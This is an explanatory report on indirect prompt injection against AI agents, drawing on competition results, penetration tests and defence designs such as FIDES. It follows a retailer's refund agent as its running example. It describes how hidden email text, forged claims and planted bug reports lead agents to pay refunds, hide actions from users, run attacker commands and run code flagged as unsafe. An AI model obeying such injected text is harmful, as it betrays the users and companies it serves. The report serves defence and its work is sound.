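Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and several model providers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates, by 464 participants against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5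 Pro.

The table lists these figures alongside others that a provider or application company might quote. The first three rows come from the competition and its follow-up, the next three from Chen and colleagues, and the last from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Model | What attackers targeted | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated agents, 37 scenarios | About 12,000 | Yes, with live feedback | No application checks; reasoning mode off | 0.5% of attempts |
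| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | About 19,600 | Yes, with live feedback | No application checks; reasoning mode on | 8.5% of attempts |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Simulated agents, 41 scenarios | 2,679 attacks that had beaten other models | No | No application checks | 16% of attacks |
| GPT-5.5 | DTaP agent tasks | Fixed attacks | No | OpenClaw harness | 20.8% of cases |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DTaP agent tasks | Fixed attacks | No | Claude Code harness | 8.1% of cases |
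| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 80 AgentDojo tasks | Up to 800 per task | Yes, automatically | Training, plus repeating the user's request | 8.8% of tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chat about weapons | About 198,000 | Yes, for bounties | Probe and classifier | 1 high-risk vulnerability |

The models can't be ranked by the last column because its figures weren't all measured the same way. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while SecPO's 8.8% is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded. When counted by scenario instead, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of 37, or 35%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran in different harnesses, so the software around the models may explain part of the gap between them.

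How well a provider's defence performs in tests depends most on whether the attackers adapt to it. Meta-SecAlign's version of Qwen3.6-27B let through 2.2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an attacker who revised their attempts succeeded on 78.8% of tasks. The low figure shows mainly that the model had learned to recognise old attacks.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Including cases where the agent didn't hide it, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 16%. These figures are more relevant to the retailer, which loses $180 either way.

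But unlike the blender customer, the competitors could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn with the agent, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

The models in the competition are also several releases old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the deployed service may do better. But an application company can't estimate its expected losses from a comparison with an older model.

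Newer contests may help. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, and another challenge targets production agent harnesses, which are closer to what application companies run.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each of *k* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

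| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A model that resists 99 attacks in 100 will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who can try 100 times. Limiting attempts helps. If the retailer stops processing a customer's emails automatically after 20 suspicious ones, the customer's chance of a successful attack falls from 63% to 18%.

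Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. If one malicious paragraph in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. A customer who picks one of these paragraphs at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of a refund, but the formula gives 63%.

The competition shows some of this unevenness. Opus 4.5 faced about 324 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios should have been broken at least once, but only 13 were. Competitors could choose which scenarios to focus on, which explains part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

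The formula is too optimistic for the defender when attackers learn from earlier attempts. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked, and at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. So an attacker who starts with a 0.5% chance and finds a working attack has at least a 50% chance on the next attempt by reusing it. Competitors also didn't run out of ideas, as successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest.

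### One attack, many applications

The forty shops from the first section all use agents on the same model, so a malicious email that fools one agent is likely to fool others. If each shop instead had an independent 1% chance of paying out on such an email, there would be a 33% chance that at least one paid and almost no chance that ten did.

The attacker can open his own account with the provider and practise there instead of on the shops. He builds a rough copy of a support agent and revises his paragraph until it works. Each shop then receives only one email, so a limit of 20 suspicious emails per customer never takes effect.

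Application companies give their models different instructions and tools, but this variation provides only limited protection. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The template presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel.

Models from different providers don't fail independently. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%. Attacks on weak models transferred much less well, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus 4.5. If an application company has two models check every refund, it can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, because an attack that fools the stronger model will often fool the weaker one.

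A false alarm can spread in the same way. If a provider's classifier wrongly flags questions about oven cleaner as questions about chemical weapons, the agents of every kitchen shop that uses the model may be unable to answer them.

### How robust a model can be on its own

Chen and colleagues claim that their model, with no other defence, matches GPT-5.5's resistance to 800 attack attempts per task on AgentDojo. They estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least a hundred times the size of their model and note that it has several proprietary defences. Anthropic is more pessimistic, writing in its March submission to the US government that "no model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs."

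The two positions are compatible. Chen and colleagues show that better training can cut successful attacks by about nine tenths with modest drawbacks, which is a strong reason to expect more from providers. They don't show that training can stop every attack. Their model resisted all 949 of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but an attacker who adapted succeeded in 7 of 80 tasks. The phrase "no other defence" is also slightly inaccurate, because the AgentDojo tests repeated the user's request to the model, which is a simple defence.

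Earlier results support Anthropic's caution. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported single-digit attack success rates, but newer attacks later succeeded more than 95% of the time. Anthropic's first classifiers did well until its own testers found two new kinds of attack. SecPO's test was fair because it used attack methods that were absent from the training, but people will now design attacks specifically against SecPO. Zhou and colleagues also found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks there. Results from a laboratory model may therefore be weak evidence of how well a defence protects a commercial service.

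How much the remaining risk matters depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If the retailer received 500 malicious emails a month and 1% worked, it would lose five refunds, or $900 at $180 each, and could decide to accept that loss. If the agent could email the entire customer list to a stranger, a single success would be enough to leak the list, and at the same rate that would probably happen in the first week.

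## What the application company must add

A provider can make an attack less likely to fool the model, but the application company decides what happens when one does. Microsoft suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do for a user. By that rule, the retailer's agent will pay $180 to someone who still has his blender unless the application company builds a safeguard.

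### Narrow tools and data access

A general payment tool would let the agent send any amount to any account, whereas a narrower tool takes only an order number. The narrower tool's code makes the warehouse check, confirms that the order belongs to the sender, reads the amount from the order and pays only the card used for the purchase. An injected instruction to pay a stranger fails because the tool has no field for a payee.

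The same applies to data. Anthropic points out that an agent that reads email may not need to read all of it. If the retailer's agent can see only the sender's own orders, no email can get it to reveal another shopper's address. Eykholt and colleagues, the IBM penetration testers, recommend basing access on the current task and whose data it involves. They consider a fixed role too coarse, because outside text can influence what an agent does.

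These limits make some honest customers wait for a clerk, such as those whose card has expired or who write from a work email address. The limits fail when someone widens them for a good reason, for example by letting the agent search all orders to trace lost parcels. They also fail if an attacker can forge the sender's address, so the mail server has to authenticate it.

*CapLite* (2026) measured the effect of one such check on agents that run on small models. The check requires the values in security-relevant fields of a tool call to come from the user's request, not from anything the agent came across while working. Without the check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded (1.4%), and the share of honest tasks that the agents completed was 5.6 percentage points higher. The retailer can't copy this design directly, because the request itself may come from the attacker. Its refund tool has to take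 the values from the order database.

### Separating content from instructions

Stripping invisible text would remove the white paragraph from the blender email and hardly inconvenience honest customers. A guardrail that looks for instructions would inconvenience them more, because it will sometimes block a customer who writes "refund me immediately".

Neither of these, nor a label marking the email as untrusted, stops a customer who writes in ordinary black text that the warehouse has confirmed the return, because that is a claim and not an instruction. Eykholt and colleagues found a similar weakness in the first product they tested, the assistant that proposes fixes for software bugs. When an error message in a bug report didn't match the actual code, the assistant often relied on the report, so the testers could steer its fixes by inventing errors.

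Some filters also block a lot of legitimate work. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 8 of 41 defences examine everything the agent has read as a whole and abandon the entire task if they detect an attack. A customer who forwards a suspicious email to ask whether the shop sent it would get no answer if the filter detected an attack in the email.

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can also be attacked through those notes. Anthropic warns that an agent may save misleading content during routine work and act on it long after the filter has cleared the original text. The retailer's agent might wrongly note that a customer's returns are "pre-approved" and act on the note a month later. Keeping each customer's notes separate confines the damage to that customer's orders, but it also prevents the agent from using what it learns from one customer to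 help another.

### Outgoing traffic and sandboxing

Limits on outgoing traffic mainly stop data theft. The retailer's agent could have permission to contact only the order, warehouse and payment systems, and to email only the address on the order. An injected instruction to send the customer list to an outside server would then fail. The drawback is that the agent can't look at a courier's tracking page until someone adds that site to the systems it may contact.

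An agent can still leak data through the channels it is allowed to use. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The retailer's agent can put anything it has read into its reply to the customer, which is another reason to limit what it can read.

A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach. It does not prevent the blender refund, because the agent pays refunds through a permitted tool. A sandbox is essential if the application company lets the agent run code, for instance to read spreadsheets that wholesale customers attach.

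Eykholt and colleagues showed what can happen without these limits by attacking the bug-fixing assistant in an isolated copy of its production system. Anyone who could view a code repository could file a bug report. Once the repository's owner had tagged the report, instructions in it got the assistant to run commands the testers chose. The attack bypassed the developers' list of permitted commands, which they had compiled from those the assistant used often in benchmark tests.

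The assistant's container allowed outgoing connections, so the testers could control it from their own server. Through the container, they reached cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. A sandbox without access to that storage would have limited the attack to one repository, even after the command list failed.

The testers had the source code of the first product, which sped up their work, but they believe a determined attacker could have managed without it. The second product let users run Python code by design, and its container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and placed few limits on requests to the operating system. Eykholt and colleagues recommend four basic controls for every agent: sandboxing, fine-grained access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and logging with monitoring.

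### Approval by a person

A clerk who approves refunds can stop the blender email by checking the warehouse records, but at 20 seconds each, 300 checks a day would take 100 minutes. Anthropic notes that requiring approval for every action removes much of the benefit of an agent.

People who see hundreds of approval requests also start to approve them without checking, which Anthropic calls consent fatigue. The retailer could therefore require approval for refunds only when they exceed $50 or when the warehouse record is missing or late. Actions that nobody can reverse, such as a message to every customer, should always require approval.

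Approval also fails if the approver can't see the attack. For example, the instructions that the testers hid in bug reports appeared only as blank space on the web page. The retailer's clerk should see the order, the warehouse record and the email's plain text. A summary written by the agent would be a poor substitute, because the email may have influenced the agent.

### Logs

Logs rarely stop the first attack, but they can help stop later ones. The retailer needs a record that connects each email with the prompt, the tool call and the refund. The harness is the natural place to keep this record because every action passes through it. The retailer could then alert staff when the agent pays several refunds without matching returns.

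Eykholt and colleagues found that developers didn't always record the agent's intermediate steps. Ordinary system logs showed what the agent had done to the computer but not why, and monitoring seldom blocked an action in time because developers didn't want to slow the agent down. Detailed logs also create a second copy of customers' names and addresses that the application company must protect.

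The application should log why it blocked an action, but not tell the attacker. The bug-fixing assistant posted detailed comments even when an attack failed, which helped the testers improve their next attempt. If the retailer's agent tells the blender customer which check he failed, he knows what to change when he tries again.

### Designs that assume the model will fail

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test of whether an agent has too much freedom. In one session, it should have no more than two of these properties:

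- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or another reliable check. The retailer's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and pays refunds. It would be useless if it couldn't read emails or look up orders, so the application company has to restrict refunds with the warehouse check or a clerk's approval.

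Meta published no evaluation of the rule and warns that a user may still approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule can also be too lenient. An agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies on a shop's public page might have no private data, but an injection could still make it insult customers.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more precise design from Microsoft called FIDES. It tracks where each piece of information came from and uses ordinary program code to decide which actions the agent may take:

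1. **Label the data.** Each piece of data carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.
2. **Combine the labels.** Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any source was. Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.
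3. **Hide untrusted text.** The harness stores the text in a variable, and the *planner*, the model that chooses the actions, sees only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.
4. **Question the text indirectly.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the hidden text and answers the planner's questions. The planner can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list.
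5. **Check each tool call.** A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted information. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents.

If the planner opens a variable and reads the text itself, its context counts as untrusted, and the checks block consequential actions from that point on.

When the blender email arrives, the planner receives a notice that a customer has written, but not the message itself. The second model picks "refund request" from a list. The planner looks up the order and the warehouse record, finds no record of a returned blender and asks the customer to send it back. If the email also asks for another shopper's address, the check on who may read the data blocks the reply.

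If the planner asks the second model whether the blender has come back, the white paragraph can still cause it to answer yes falsely. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy may allow it to influence consequential actions. But here a false yes could lead to a $180 refund. Labels record where information came from but can't establish whether it is true, so the refund tool still needs its warehouse check.

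Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. These results are for GPT-4o, and the task completion rate is an average over four simulated workplaces, each weighted equally.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
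| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted text restored some of the usefulness lost to the checks. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against the full design, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspecting each one. They left restricted answers out of the tested version, so the results don't show how safe such answers are.

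Half the legitimate tasks still failed. Some failed by design, such as banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is much like a support agent's work. Others failed because the model had trouble with variables, and the stronger model o1 did better. Both models are now old, so current ones may fail fewer tasks.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES, because an ordinary agent in real use would ask for approval before each consequential action. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, the paper's improved version of FIDES.

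Prudentia tells the planner about the security rules and lets a person approve a piece of data once. If an email contains ten tasks, the person can approve the email instead of ten actions. This saves time but makes hidden text more dangerous, because approving the blender email would also make its white paragraph trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that the person would stop any attack, but the test of the bug-fixing assistant gives reason to doubt that.

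Other researchers question how far the guarantees extend. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the good results for FIDES and similar designs come mostly from tests against fixed attacks. The guarantees also depend on correct labels, and FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds that neither FIDES nor a similar design called CaMeL gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

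Narisetty and colleagues tested a related system, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because they tried one handwritten attack on one small model. They also build security tools of this kind, and the study has not been peer-reviewed.

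An application company no longer has to build FIDES itself. FIDES became part of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). The retailer's application company would still have to label the data and write the rules.

### What another filter adds

If 1% of attacks get past the model and a filter misses 20% of those, 0.2% succeed. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 18%. This assumes that attacks that beat the model are no harder for the filter than others. If they are harder, the filter helps less:

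| Share of model-beating attacks that the filter misses | Attacks that succeed | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 100% | 1% | 63% |

A filter that stops 80% of all attacks could still fall in the last row. The attacks that beat the model make up only 1% of the total, so they could all be among the 20% that the filter misses. This is more likely if the filter is itself a language model trained on similar attacks. The application company should therefore test the filter on attacks that have already beaten the model.

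Extra filters also block more honest requests. If two independent filters each wrongly block 1% of honest requests, together they block 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A retailer that receives 10,000 honest emails a month would have 199 of them blocked instead of 100. Requiring both filters to flag an email before blocking it nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more attacks through. The next table assumes that each filter misses 20% of attacks and that their errors are independent.

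| Rule | Attacks missed | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use one filter | 20% | 1% |
| Block if either filter flags the email | 4% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag it | 36% | 0.01% |

The retailer can choose the stricter rule if it sends flagged emails to a clerk instead of rejecting them. The clerk would see about seven honest emails a day. A fully automatic service would have to reject them.

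Anthropic recommends combining different kinds of control rather than adding more of the same kind. A third text filter might fail on the same wording as the first two, whereas the warehouse check fails when the records are wrong or someone has turned it off, and the customer can't cause either by rewording his email.

### How applications weaken the defences they inherit

*Fine-tuning*, which means training the provider's model further on the application company's own examples, can undo some of the provider's work without the company noticing. Natanzi and Tang list the loss of safeguards among its risks, though they cite research from 2022 and 2023, which can't show how much today's models lose. If the retailer's application company trained its agent on old chats in which clerks granted refunds generously, the agent might learn to grant them generously to everyone.

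An application company may switch off a platform's filter because it blocks harmless questions, such as ones about oven cleaner, and forget to switch it back on. Or it may apply the filter to chat messages but not to incoming emails. In either case, the provider's published test results may not apply to the product.

Broad permissions can make the model's training irrelevant. In the second product Eykholt and colleagues tested, the model recognised a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run code without involving the model, so safety training would not have helped there. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant they reviewed, usually runs with all of its user's permissions, and its main session runs outside the sandbox by default. In theory, an injection could make it change its own settings and turn off its protections.

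Testing each layer separately can reveal these problems. To check fine-tuning, the application company can run the same attacks against the original model and the fine-tuned one. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the original and 30 succeed against the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning has probably weakened the model's defences. With only 100 attacks, a rise from one success to three could easily be chance. The company should also repeat its honest tasks, because a model that refuses everything would pass the attack test.

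Testers can check a filter by sending a known attack through every route into the product, including email, and seeing whether it reaches the model. They can check permissions without the model by sending the harness the tool calls that a fully deceived model would make. These should include a refund for a blender that the customer never returned and a request for another customer's address. If either call succeeds, the agent is safe only as long as the model never makes that call.

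## What the two companies should tell each other before launch

The provider needs to tell the application company how often malicious emails manipulate the model, because the application company can't set a sensible refund limit without that information. The provider also has to learn from the application company what the product does so that it can distinguish a busy sale from an attack. Preferably, they should exchange this information before launch.

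### NIST's question and the answers

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. Question 3(c) of NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asks what documentation or data from model developers would help the companies that build agents to manage security risks. It has three follow-up questions:

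- Does the answer differ between open and closed models?
- Which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they were mandatory or public?
- How should the parties keep such disclosures secure?

Few model providers took up the question directly. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) lists which questions each respondent addressed. Ten respondents, including Hugging Face, Lockheed Martin, Splunk, Databricks and Twilio, named 3(c) or claimed to cover every question. Amazon and Microsoft listed question 3 as a whole. The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't include 3(c).

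This doesn't show that those three had something to hide. NIST told respondents with limited time to prioritise nine other questions, and OpenAI addressed all nine, plus three more. NIST also said it would post every comment without redaction, so the consultation was a poor place to discuss which disclosures would help attackers.

Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that these threats hold back adoption, according to NIST's official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters also wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. An application company still has to work out what to ask its provider for.

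The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported non-profit, did not answer question 3(c) directly, but it warns that companies may deploy agents without robust authentication or extend them beyond their intended limits. This can expose data that the model's safety filters were not designed to protect. Better documentation could reduce the problem, because an application company can respect an agent's limits only if the provider has explained them.

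Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gave a more specific answer. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, propose digital signatures that tie an agent to its developer, model and harness. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Who can sign depends on who runs what:

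- A provider that offers a closed model through an API can confirm which model and version wrote a reply, but not which harness, tools or system prompt another company added.
- A platform that hosts an open model can confirm that the model ran on its computers.
- A company that runs an open model on its own computers could misstate any of this, so the scheme may not work there.

A signed version number would let the retailer's application company check that its test results describe the model now answering customers. The number would not show how well that model resists a malicious email. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that a signature is only as trustworthy as the signer, and they don't address the follow-up questions about dangerous disclosures. Wallsten and Oh Lam are concerned that, with identity schemes in general, the firm whose design becomes the NIST standard would gain a lasting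 commercial advantage over the others.

### What the provider should hand over

A provider could put the most useful facts on a page or two. The entries below are invented and describe a model that might run the kitchen retailer's support agent. A *surface* is a route by which hostile text reaches the model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacks tested, by surface | Emails: 12 of 2,000 attempts succeeded (0.6%). Web pages: 2 of 8,000 (0.025%). Tool output: not tested |
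| Configuration tested | Version 4.2, reasoning mode on, input filter off, sample harness with six tools, English only; attackers could revise their attempts |
| Known weaknesses | Often believes false claims about past events; resists less well in threads of more than 20 emails |
| Safeguards on by default | Input filter on for chat messages, off for emails and tool output |
| What the provider logs | Prompts for 30 days; filter alerts for 90 days, by end-user identifier |
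| Security contact | A named engineer and a deputy, who reply within one working day |

The application company would learn from this page that the filter doesn't check emails, and the blender customer's white paragraph arrives by email. It would also learn that the model tends to believe claims such as "the warehouse has confirmed the return", so it should build the warehouse check before launch.

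The rates need to be separate for each surface because an average can differ widely from the rate for the surface an application uses. In these tests, 14 of 10,000 attempts across emails and web pages succeeded, or 0.14%. The retailer's agent reads emails but never opens web pages, and the success rate for emails alone was more than four times that average.

The provider should also give the number of attempts. If it reports no successes in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be 1%, because 300 independent attempts at that rate would all fail about 5% of the time. The provider should state whether the attackers adapted to the defences, because success rates from fixed attacks can be far too low.

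A safeguard's name can mislead buyers about what it detects. According to Hayum and colleagues, Google Cloud's Agent Engine Threat Detection looks for threats to the infrastructure, such as malicious code, while Microsoft's Defender for Cloud also detects prompt injections and data leaks. A buyer could easily assume that any safeguard with "threat detection" in its name covers prompt injection. The model provider should therefore tell the application company what each safeguard looks for, which inputs it checks and whether the application company has to turn it on.

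Some safeguards also need a person to answer the model's questions. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user wants, and on the most complex tasks Claude asks in 16.4% of its turns. In the retailer's product, the person available to answer is the customer who still has his blender. If the provider explains when the model stops to ask, the application company can send those questions to a clerk.

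Known weaknesses may be the hardest information to get from a provider, which has little commercial reason to advertise them. The application company needs to know the conditions under which the model did worse, such as long threads, other languages or text that resembles a tool's output. A statement that the model "may be vulnerable to prompt injection" is too general to help because it is true of every model. The provider should also say what it did not test, because the application company could otherwise assume that an untested surface is safe.

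The security contact should be someone who can change a setting or reach an engineer who can. An account manager may reply quickly but be unable to do either. The page should also include a date and a promise to tell the application company when any entry changes.

### What a current system card supplies

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers part of this list. It reports prompt injection results, but its agent tests don't show how often attacks succeed with Anthropic's production safeguards turned on, or in a harness like the retailer's.

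Other items depend on how the application company reaches the model. If it uses Claude through Bedrock, it has to check AWS's documentation to learn whether AWS keeps the company's data and shares it with Anthropic. If it uses an OpenAI model directly, OpenAI's developer pages explain data retention and user identifiers. Its own account settings show which filters it has switched on. A public system card can't contain all of this because the details may differ between customers of the same model.

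Default safeguards can change which model a customer gets. For example, when a cybersecurity or biology request is blocked on Fable, it goes to an older Claude model. An application company that builds on Fable and handles such requests would need test results for both models.

### What the application company should tell the provider

Hayum and colleagues list ten factors that make up an agent's security profile, including its input channels, memory, permitted actions, isolation from other systems and human checkpoints. The application company could use that list to write a short profile of its product. For the retailer, it might say that the agent:

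- reads about 330 emails a day from members of the public;
- can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $200 without approval;
- keeps separate notes on each customer;
- answers questions about everything the shop sells, including oven cleaner.

If the agent suddenly handles 5,000 emails in a day, the provider knows to ask why. If a classifier for chemical weapons starts blocking questions about oven cleaner, the provider has reason to suspect a false alarm. Attackers can also lie in a profile, so the provider should take it into account but still check the account.

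The profile should also state who runs each tool. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what the tool does after a customer has approved it, while a locally installed tool stays at a version the customer can inspect. Suppose the retailer's agent uses a courier's remote tool to track parcels. If an attacker takes over that tool, its replies can carry injected instructions to the model, even though nobody at the retailer or the application company has changed anything.

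The application company can pass some of this information to the model itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's description mark an action as destructive or irreversible. Marking the refund tool this way may make the model pause before paying. Anthropic says no such signal is fully reliable on its own, so the code still has to enforce the refund limits.

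Application companies have a good reason not to tell providers everything, because Anthropic and other providers also build products, and a detailed description of a new product could end up with a competitor. The contract can restrict the profile to security uses. The profile can also leave out the system prompt, the customer list and the exact rules for detecting fraud, none of which the provider needs in order to recognise unusual traffic.

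#### Identifying one abuser among many users

The application company has to design its user identifiers carefully. If it scrambles email addresses with a standard public method, anyone who has a list of addresses can scramble them the same way and look for matches. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. Under EU data protection law, the resulting identifier is still personal data for the application company, because the company can link it back to a customer.

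The company also has to decide how far an identifier should follow someone. Suppose it serves 30 retailers from one provider account:

| Design | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Same identifier at all 30 shops | A block at one shop works at the others | The provider can see that one person uses several shops |
| Different identifier at each shop | The provider can't use it to link a person's activity across shops | A blocked attacker can move to the next shop |
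| New identifier every month | The provider can't build up a long history | A block lasts only until the next change |

For shops that sell kitchen goods, separate identifiers seem enough, since one abuser can do little harm and most customers have done nothing wrong. The case for identifiers that work across customers is stronger for a service that answers biology questions.

No design helps much if the attacker can easily get a new identity, and a new email address takes only a minute to create. An identifier based on an account with a past purchase is harder to replace, although it doesn't cover people who write before they buy. Customers whom the provider blocks by mistake also need a way to regain access, because they will see only that the shop's assistant has stopped replying. The application company should send their messages to a clerk and be able to ask the provider to review the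 block.

Identifiers are also less useful if the provider keeps no history. Hayum and colleagues suggest voluntary guidelines for keeping metadata and records of agents' behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days, with restricted access and only for security purposes. Such records might show that one customer triggered 20 alerts in a week without revealing what he wrote. That would be enough to restrict him, but the provider couldn't study his white paragraph unless the application company had kept a copy.

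### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give companies that plan to build on those models documentation that lets them understand the models' capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. General-purpose models include the large language models behind most agents.

Annex XII lists the minimum contents. They include:

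- the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy;
- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- how it interacts with outside hardware and software;
- what a builder needs in order to integrate it;
- information about its training data.

The list does not mention jailbreaks, prompt injection or attack success rates. A provider could therefore supply every item without telling the application company how the model handles a malicious email.

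An application company could argue that vulnerability to prompt injection is a "limitation" that Article 53 requires the provider to explain. The argument is stronger if the Act classes the company's product as high-risk, as it does software that ranks job applicants. Once Article 15 applies, such a product will have to resist manipulation, and its builder can hardly ensure this without knowing how the model fails. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so its builder would have to rely on the general wording of Article 53.

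The Act does require providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing, and Annex XI requires them to describe it. Providers must give this description to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but application companies have no right to see it. The Act also protects trade secrets, and it exempts many free, open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

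Model providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to give application companies, on request, any further information they need to understand the model or comply with the EU AI Act, normally within 14 days. An application company could also use this commitment to ask how often attacks succeed on each surface, though the provider might reply that the information is confidential or unnecessary.

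The documentation duty took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Application companies can complain to the AI Office if they think a provider has broken the rules. It is too early to know whether the Commission will treat adversarial weaknesses as limitations that providers must disclose, so an application company should put the handover list in its contract.

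A common standard could eventually serve some of the same purposes elsewhere. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a first public draft written for NIST. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect voluntary NIST standards to become benchmarks in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. They also report a warning from an association of app developers that guidance written with very large companies in mind could shut out small ones. That is a good reason to keep the handover short.

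### What to publish and what to keep back

Disclosure can help attackers, but how much depends on what a provider discloses. An attacker who learns that 0.6% of email attacks succeed may concentrate on email, which he would probably have tried anyway. He can also open an account and measure the rate himself. A five-person application company is less likely to have the time or skill to run 2,000 attacks, so keeping the rate secret mostly hurts the defenders.

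Publishing a working attack is risky because it will often work again. Anyone who reads it can use it at once, while defenders may need weeks to respond. Disclosing a known weakness is less clearly harmful because it can help both attackers and defenders. If a provider reveals that its model does worse in threads of more than 20 emails, an attacker can write longer threads, but the application company can start a new conversation after ten emails.

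A provider can handle this conflict by dividing the information into three tiers:

| Who receives it | What they receive | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Success rates by surface, configuration tested, default safeguards, how to report a weakness | Buyers can compare models, and attackers learn little they couldn't find out |
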